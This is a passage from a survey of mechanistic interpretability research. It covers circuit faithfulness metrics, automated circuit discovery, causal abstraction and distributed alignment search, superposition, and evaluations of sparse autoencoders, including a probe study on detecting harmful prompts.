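Faithfulness measures whether the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. "Interpretability in the Wild" (2022) tested this by replacing the activations of all heads outside the circuit with their averages over sentences containing three different names. The logit gap between the correct and incorrect names shrank by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original.

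Completeness measures whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after both lose the same heads. They did when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or one group at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the two 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the model's original logit difference.

Minimality requires that every head in the circuit matter. Each head did so in at least one situation, changing the logit gap by at least 1% of the gap's original size.

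Faithfulness is the weakest of these tests. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a logit gap within 0.1 of the whole model's, but removing heads at random or by group showed that it was clearly less complete.

The circuit also suggested a way to cause errors. If GPT-2 finds "Mary" by excluding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" too should lead it to make mistakes. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the sentence about John's gift raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit, however, that someone could have found the trick without the circuit.

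Their account covers only attention. The model cannot do the task without the feed-forward blocks after the first layer, and they left the role of those blocks to later work. The account also covers only 15 sentence templates in one small model. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads with the most direct influence on the answer did not attend to either name.

### Searching for circuits automatically

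Wang and colleagues chose by hand which heads to patch next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this step with an algorithm called ACDC. A researcher still has to choose a behaviour, write prompts and corrupted versions of them, and decide how finely to divide the network. ACDC then searches the connections between components, starting at the output and working backwards:

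1. It replaces what one connection carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
2. It measures how far the output probabilities are from those of the intact model, using a standard measure called the KL divergence, $D$.
3. If $D$ has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, it removes the connection for good. Otherwise it restores the connection and tries the next one.

If $G$ is the intact model and $H$ is what remains of it, ACDC removes connection $e$ when

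$$D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

One test of ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for circuits, used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

A search like this handles redundancy badly. If two connections carry the same information, ACDC drops the one it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the resulting circuit works but omits one of the connections the model uses. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the testing order changed the result. ACDC also missed the negative name movers unless $\tau$ was very small.

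"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" judges ACDC mainly by whether it reproduces circuits that people had already found, and warns that those circuits probably contain errors.

### Scores that depend on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the Mary-and-John circuit and found that its 87% score depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues had measured it. Some equally reasonable methods gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did, while others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit put the wrong name ahead. Cutting connections instead of whole heads raised the scores, and replacing activations at every position lowered them.

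A circuit's score even depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit gap by the model's. Suppose the model's logit gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. If you average first, the circuit recovers 2/2.5, or 80%. If you divide first, it recovers 50% and 200%, for an average of 125%. A good average can also hide poor matches on individual prompts, as it does here. On the real prompts, scores varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

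Part of the disagreement arises because the methods remove different information. Replacing a head's output with its average keeps whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing the output with zeros removes that shared information too, so the circuit must also determine that a name comes next. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until the researcher also specifies how to remove the rest of the model. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had used the same method.

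Some careful studies still report faithfulness scores far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model.

### How well the methods work now

To make such scores comparable, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed the prompts, the corrupted versions and the measure. Their benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

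$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit gap between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. Each method has to produce circuits of many sizes. The circuit-model distance is the average of $|1 - f|$ over all sizes, so 0 is a perfect score. A second measure averages $f$ itself, for researchers who only want the components that help.

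The strongest methods estimate the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to small changes. This is much faster than patching each connection in turn. Later in 2025, three teams entered new methods in a competition that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Some entries combined several methods' estimates. Others dropped connections that seemed to help on some samples and hurt on others. The table gives circuit-model distances, where lower is better:

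| Task and model | Random circuit | Best in MIB | Best competition entry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice about colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Multiple choice about colours, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Harder school science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | no entry |

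The methods clearly beat random choice, including on a model with 8 billion parameters. Across the benchmark, they do best on simple arithmetic and the Mary-and-John sentences. Researchers had already studied both tasks extensively, and the new entries added little there. But the methods may do worse on small circuits than these averages suggest. A method would score 0.02 if its circuits recovered nothing with less than 2% of the connections and everything with more. In GPT-2 small, 2% is still about 640 connections.

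A circuit can also reproduce a model's behaviour without containing the right connections. Mueller and colleagues tested this on a network they had trained to use a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. They measured how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one. The best method did so 81% of the time. Patching every connection individually, which had given the best circuits for GPT-2 small, did so only 28% of the time, worse than the 44% for random ranking. They used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which may explain part of the failure.

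A correct list of connections does not show what each part does. Conmy and colleagues left that step to people, and researchers now try to use AI agents for it. The Mary-and-John circuit has become a poor test of these agents because it is so well known that an agent that reports it may be repeating its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main groups of heads and their roles, and credits the discovery to Anthropic.

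## 2021–2026: when a model can be said to run an algorithm

Researchers can guess an algorithm first and then test whether the network runs it, instead of finding a circuit and then working out what its parts do. Under causal abstraction, the theory behind such tests, a network runs an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network always lead to the same answer.

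### Swapping a subtotal

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A person might add $a$ and $b$ first and then add $c$. To test whether the network does the same, you need a map from the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. For example, the map might pair the subtotal $a + b$ with a group of neurons hypothesized to hold it.

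You then perform an interchange intervention. You run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations of those neurons. Then you run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace their activations with the saved ones. If the neurons hold the subtotal, the network now adds 9 and 3 and answers 12. If they hold only $a$, it adds 4, 2 and 3 and answers 9. If the network does not use them, it still answers 6. This is activation patching, except that you use the algorithm to predict the exact answer.

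One pair of inputs proves little. If the neurons held $b + c$ instead, the network would add 1 and 11 and also answer 12. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, N_{V \leftarrow s_i}(x_i) = A_{v \leftarrow s_i}(x_i) \,\big]$$

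Here $N_{V \leftarrow s_i}(x_i)$ is the network's answer to input $x_i$ when the neurons $V$ have the values they take on input $s_i$. $A_{v \leftarrow s_i}(x_i)$ is the algorithm's answer after the same swap of its variable $v$. The bracket counts as 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. With invented answers, a test might look like this:

| Input | Swapped in from | Prediction for $a + b$ | Prediction for $b + c$ | Network's answer |
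|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 9) | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| (2, 0, 7) | (3, 3, 1) | 13 | 6 | 13 |
| (5, 4, 0) | (1, 1, 8) | 2 | 14 | 9 |

The IIA is 75% for $a + b$ and 25% for $b + c$. The swap had no effect in the last row, so the $a + b$ hypothesis is good but incomplete.

Geiger and colleagues used the method on networks that judge whether one sentence, such as "every baker eats no bread", follows from another. A network based on BERT got 88% right and partly matched an algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network got 46% right and did not match it. But a network can answer accurately without matching the algorithm. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), BERT trained on extra examples had consistently excellent accuracy on the same kind of task but a very low IIA.

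### Learning where a variable is

A network may store a variable along directions that cut across many neurons, in which case swapping whole neurons will miss it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and several co-authors proposed in 2023, finds such directions by training. It replaces the activation $h_{\text{base}}$ with

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(1 - m) \circ R\,h_{\text{base}} + m \circ R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

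The matrix $R$ rotates an activation into new coordinates, and $R^{\top}$ rotates it back. The list $m$ has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the others, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Training adjusts $R$, with the model's parameters fixed, until the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended DAS so that training also chooses how many coordinates to swap. They applied it to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters. They told Alpaca to answer "yes" if an amount of money lay between two prices and "no" otherwise, which it did correctly 85% of the time. They then tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task:

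| What the algorithm computes on the way | Highest IIA |
|---|---:|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% |
| The midpoint between the prices | 70% |
| The two prices as a single interval | 72% |

With random rotations instead of trained ones, the scores were about 50% for the two algorithms that check a boundary and 60% for the others. Alpaca therefore seems to check boundaries. The algorithm with one check scored higher than the one with two, but Alpaca may still use the upper price. The simpler algorithm doesn't specify how the model handles that price, so fewer results could contradict it.

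For Alpaca, $R$ contains 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so training might create a link between the variable and the answer instead of finding one. Wu and colleagues checked this by training a rotation on one pair of prices, 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, and reusing it for 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. The IIA was 94% on the original prices and 95% on the new ones. Other rotations still had an IIA of 83% when irrelevant text came before the instruction, or when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False".

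They also ran DAS on a model of the same design with random parameters, which could not do the task. IIA reached 69% in places, about the score from always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% on every transfer test. A decent score on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence, and the transfer tests are the best reason to believe the result for Alpaca.

### A path the network does not normally use

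A swap can also produce the predicted answer through a part of the network that is idle in ordinary use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is zero for every input, so only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output. To change the input from 1 to 5 by patching, you can replace $h_3$. But patching along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ also works. It changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because $h_1$ differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds half of that difference to $h_2$, which does affect the output.

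They found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the Mary-and-John sentences, the correct answer depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this position among the neurons of a feed-forward block, and patching it removed 47% of the logit gap between the names. Yet replacing all of the block's neuron values at once slightly widened the gap. The block reduces 3,072 neuron values to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect dropped from 47% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, with 141% before and 128% after.

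This may also explain why ROME can edit a fact at layers where tracing does not find it. According to Makelov and colleagues, the edit can activate an idle path through a block whether or not the block stores the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They point out that $h_3$, which everyone considers the right direction in the toy network, also fails the test. Removing the part that does not affect the output changes (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

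The shortfall comes from the vector's reduced length. If you rescale it to length one, as patching along a direction requires, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. The direction between $h_1$ and $h_2$ then passes too, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. We therefore cannot use this network to tell whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit gap, because several components often contribute to the same task and three effects of this size combined would reliably change the answer. Under either interpretation, the patch gives no reason to believe that the block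 normally carries the name's position.

The reply also criticises an experiment on facts because the researchers trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may do no more than make the model output the second fact's answer.

### Any algorithm, any network

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network, under five assumptions:

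- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as is true of texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to line up with the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The assumption about different inputs is realistic, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that ordinary training almost never produces a model that violates it. The assumption about possible answers can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

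If an activation identifies the input, a flexible enough map can compute any variable of any algorithm from it. After a swap, the map can pick an activation that makes the remaining layers give whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The map, rather than the network, is then carrying out the algorithm, so it could make our adding network appear to compute $b + c$ first even if the network starts with $a + b$. Pimentel and colleagues had shown that ideal probes have the same problem.

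Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps on Pythia language models, using Mary-and-John sentences and an algorithm with one inner variable for the order of the names. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

The largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only once training had finished. This suggests that the linear map was measuring something about the model, although Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify this intuition formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model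 itself, so they too can contribute to solving the task.

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues also trained a small network to take four short lists of numbers and answer "yes" if the first two were equal and the last two were equal, or if neither pair was. One algorithm for this task stayed at about 50% even with flexible maps, apparently because the maps were too small. The flexible maps also failed when the Mary-and-John test sentences contained names absent from training.

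### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Restricting the maps does not guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

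The network was so small that they could test every circuit in it, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of the 85, they counted the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit all the activations. There were 536 on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their variables. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, with some for each algorithm.

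As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it had fewer neurons to spare for each gate.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. Apart from some added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, whereas a language model can receive an enormous number of different sentences. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem isn't limited to logic gates.

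In November 2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reported a similar test on trained language models from three families. The researchers could not try every explanation of a whole model, so they took small groups of neurons that seemed to control the answer to a question and tested every subset of each group. Several subsets often worked when the model's confidence in its answer was low, but this happened less often when its confidence was high.

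Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. But explanations that fit every test so far may still make different predictions about the next case. Acid and an unknown nutrient both explained why lemons cured scurvy, but only the nutrient explanation predicted that limes would work less well.

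### Stricter tests

The simplest response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, which they recommend if there is reason to think the model encodes the variable linearly. There is good evidence that models encode grammatical number this way. For other variables, a researcher who finds nothing with a linear map cannot tell whether the model lacks the variable or encodes it nonlinearly. Allowing more complex maps brings back the old argument about how powerful a probe should be.

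Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this problem to an older one in philosophy. Early theories held that a physical system runs a program if one can map its states to the program's states so that changes in one correspond to changes in the other. Critics argued that this condition was far too easy to satisfy. Geiger, Harding and Icard want the mapping to hold under interventions as well, and argue that the remaining questions about which mappings to allow are best studied through generalisation and prediction.

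Some explanations fail when tested on new inputs. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used DAS to look for the carried digit in sums of four-digit numbers. The researchers trained DAS on 1,024 pairs of problems for each of two versions of a model. On 64 new pairs, swapping the supposed carry gave exactly the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. These results don't support a claim that the search found the carried digit, but the models may still compute it, since DAS can miss a variable.

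An average score also may not show which inputs an explanation works on. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) sorts inputs by whether swaps between them give the predicted answers, then trains a classifier to recognise the inputs on which the explanation holds. In a small logic task, the researchers used the remaining inputs to improve their original algorithm. This method suits cases like our adding network, where the explanation was right three times out of four and the obvious next step is to find out how the failures differ from the successes.

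Similar checks have exposed weaknesses in circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that finding a circuit from a different but equivalent set of examples can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes a method with guarantees against this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent for a given task, but largely because the same feed-forward blocks also appeared in circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between tasks but were not consistent within a task.

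Some differences between explanations are harmless. Two networks might encode the same concept in a block of several numbers but use different numbers within the block. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that re-encoding each block separately and moving its numbers to other positions doesn't break any causal abstraction that assigns one concept to each block, as long as the researcher updates the map from blocks to concepts to match.

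Any re-encoding that mixes blocks breaks at least one such abstraction. Suppose one network stores two yes-or-no variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, while another stores $x_2$ and whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. To set $x_1$ to "no" in the second network, you must copy $x_2$ into the other slot, so neither slot represents $x_1$ on its own. Zaghw and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should intervene on whole blocks rather than on single numbers inside them. Their theorem takes the blocks as given, and their only experiment used small artificial networks, so their work leaves open how to find the right blocks in a language model.

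## 2022–2026: the search for the right units, from neurons to sparse features and back

To describe a mechanism, you have to divide the system into parts. Neurons are the obvious choice in a neural network because each has a single value at each position, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that one of its neurons responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model at Anthropic, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

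Suppose a later neuron takes input from the cat-and-car neuron. You can't tell from the weight between them whether the later neuron is using information about cats or about cars, and this ambiguity multiplies along a circuit. Ten neurons with four meanings each allow $4^{10}$, or about a million, combined interpretations.

### Five concepts in two numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic proposed superposition as an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They hypothesized that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap.

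They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of numbers $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, $x$ had five entries, each standing for a concept, and $h$ had two entries. When all five concepts were usually present, the network represented only the two most important ones. When each was usually absent, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

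The directions to the corners, labelled A to E, each have a length of one. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so their dot product is 0.31. The dot product of non-neighbouring directions is −0.81. If only A is present, the readings for A to E are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only A.

If A and C are both present, their readings partly cancel, leaving 0.19 each. B, which lies between them, gets 0.31 from each, for a total of 0.62. Only B remains after the subtraction, so the network outputs the one concept of the three that is absent.

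Overlapping directions are therefore worthwhile only if concepts rarely occur together. If each of the five is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 2% of the inputs that contain any concept contain more than one. If each is present half the time, the figure is 84%. Most concepts in text are rare, and a typical sentence has nothing to do with Korean, DNA or bridges. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for many directions that barely overlap.

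In the pentagon, if A points along the first of the two numbers in $h$, that number is positive for three different concepts. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic neurons, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that other arrangements do too. For example, a network with two neurons could represent two concepts along directions rotated 45° from the neurons' axes. Each neuron would then respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

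### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along overlapping directions, one can try to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those values:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b$$

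Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Training runs the language model on a large amount of text, collects its activations, and adjusts the SAE to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the value of each active feature. Without it, the SAE could reconstruct activations accurately by combining thousands of features at a time, none of which would have to be meaningful. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions, without activating fewer features.

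If an activation contains a single feature's direction with strength $s$, the SAE minimises $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$. The best value is $f = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a strength of 3 becomes 2.8 and a strength of 0.15 becomes 0. The penalty removes weak features, as intended, but it also understates strong ones. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the largest values.

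Another side effect, called absorption, is harder to fix. A feature for words that begin with S may stay at zero on the word "short" because the SAE has a separate feature for "short" whose direction already includes "begins with S", and training favors fewer active features. A feature with a simple label can therefore have exceptions that can't be predicted from the label.

To label a feature, a person, or more often another language model, reads the passages on which the feature is most active and writes a short description. Researchers test the description by giving it to a language model that has not seen those passages and checking how well the model predicts where the feature will be active in new text.

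### From 4,096 features to 34 million

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied SAEs to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. It had features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and other recognisable kinds of text. An annotator scored the interpretability of neurons and features from 0 to 14 without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

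In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues moved to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and trained three SAEs on the residual stream at its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

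One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version. It brought up the bridge when people asked for a cookie recipe but stayed fluent, according to the podcast episode *Finding Millions of Readable Concepts Inside a Real, Deployed AI Model* (2026).

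The feature's activation on text in different languages and on pictures is better evidence than the intervention that it represents the bridge and not just the words "Golden Gate". The intervention shows that the feature can influence what Claude writes. But it set the feature's activation far outside the normal range, so it provides little evidence of what the feature does when Claude answers an ordinary question about San Francisco.

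The missing 35% of the variance also mattered. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction typically makes a language model's next-token predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Circuit analysis requires SAEs at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse.

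The usual score hid this because it compared the damage from inserting the SAE with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero. With invented numbers, if the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the SAE and 12 with the layer at zero, the SAE "recovers" 95% of the loss. But loss gets harder to reduce as models improve, so the last half point may take most of the training. When Bushnaq made this point, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed but added that a rise in loss is difficult to convert into lost computing power.

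### Plain probes did better

Nanda's team had put a great deal of work into SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported how SAEs performed on a practical task. Nobody knows the "true" features of a language model, so the team could not check SAE features against them. They instead chose a task that matters even to people with no interest in interpretability, which was to detect prompts in which the user intends harm, including prompts unlike any in the training data.

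They had reason to expect SAEs to help. A linear probe on the full activation can use any of thousands of dimensions, including some that reflect accidental patterns in the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features has fewer chances to fit such patterns.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. The team added jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to comply, to some harmful requests. They also put harmful-sounding text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from the training set, such as repeating the text in capitals. All probes took their input from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

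Linear probes on the full activations were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on the single best SAE feature could not fit the training set. With about 20 features, a probe did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team then trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation, and these also did significantly worse than ordinary probes on the unfamiliar prompts. This is the most informative result because these probes could use every feature at once, so their lower performance suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent.

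The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. SAE features had revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the main experiments, so the plain probes could not rely on them either.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 classification datasets. They made the task harder by using few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods and choosing the best method for each dataset did not reliably beat choosing among the standard methods alone. Simple methods also matched SAEs at spotting accidental patterns in data, the one task on which SAEs had done well in the DeepMind team's tests.

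Newer SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. But *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the same project, warns that reconstruction accuracy may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

### Good labels for a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because they had deliberately not corrected for the thousands of comparisons involved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and uses sparse autoencoders as one example.

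Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models with random parameters. An automated labelling system described the features of these untrained models about as well as those of trained models. The usual measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar.

Features from trained models may still be meaningful. Even a random network passes along which word it received, so an SAE can find a feature that is active only on "bridge", which is very easy to describe. Probes had similarly been able to label parts of speech by recognising words. A good average label score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found anything the model learned. A feature that responds to the same bridge in English, Japanese and photographs would be much harder to get from a random network.

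Smith and colleagues noticed another way average scores can mislead. In a random sample of features, one that is active on every other token counts as much as one that is active on one token in a million. Their SAEs had a few very frequent features that were hard to describe, so the team proposed weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

### What SAEs remain good for

Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority but still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating strange behaviour in models. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought they had drawn the wrong lesson from the probing results. He argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better to unfamiliar data when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and that this could be false even with a perfect SAE.

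His point is fair for the probes limited to a few features, but it doesn't explain why probes on the full reconstruction did worse. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the probing results were only part of the reason for the change. SAEs had also failed at other tasks, their features had flaws such as absorption, and most of their successes seemed contrived. The researcher argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding a use for them shouldn't have been so hard.

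Marks valued SAEs for cases where researchers know what is wrong with a classifier but lack the data to fix it. For example, a classifier might learn to guess people's professions from biographies in which all the nurses are women and all the professors are men, so no training example shows whether it is using gender or profession. With an SAE, a person can read the labels of the features the classifier relies on and remove those related to gender. Marks and colleagues had done this successfully. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks accepts that this made the result less impressive. However, deleting words would not help with a concept that has no telltale words.

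By the end of this exchange, the two sides mostly agreed. Both regarded SAEs as a way to group activations and generate hypotheses, much like other clustering methods, and no longer as a way to list the concepts a model really uses.

### Smaller circuits from plain neurons

Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they thought neurons would not work as units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), first released by the research lab Transluce in November 2025, suggests that earlier comparisons put neurons at an unfair disadvantage. The team searched Llama 3.1 8B for subject–verb agreement circuits, using 300 pairs of phrases to find each circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

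Earlier studies had compared SAE features with a feed-forward block's output, the shorter list of numbers it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the values of the block's neurons instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suspect this is because the block applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a distinct role that the individual output numbers lack.

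The researchers also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. The new method, RelP, replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that are exact for the given input, and it needs one calculation instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost completely, and removing them destroyed that preference. The model has 458,752 neurons at each position. The SAE circuits were no smaller, and they could also include a term that nobody can label, the SAE's reconstruction error, if its estimated importance was high enough.

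A small circuit of neurons removes one argument for SAEs, which was that only learned features make circuits small enough to study. The circuit's size doesn't show that its neurons have simple meanings.

### "Neural networks are already clean"

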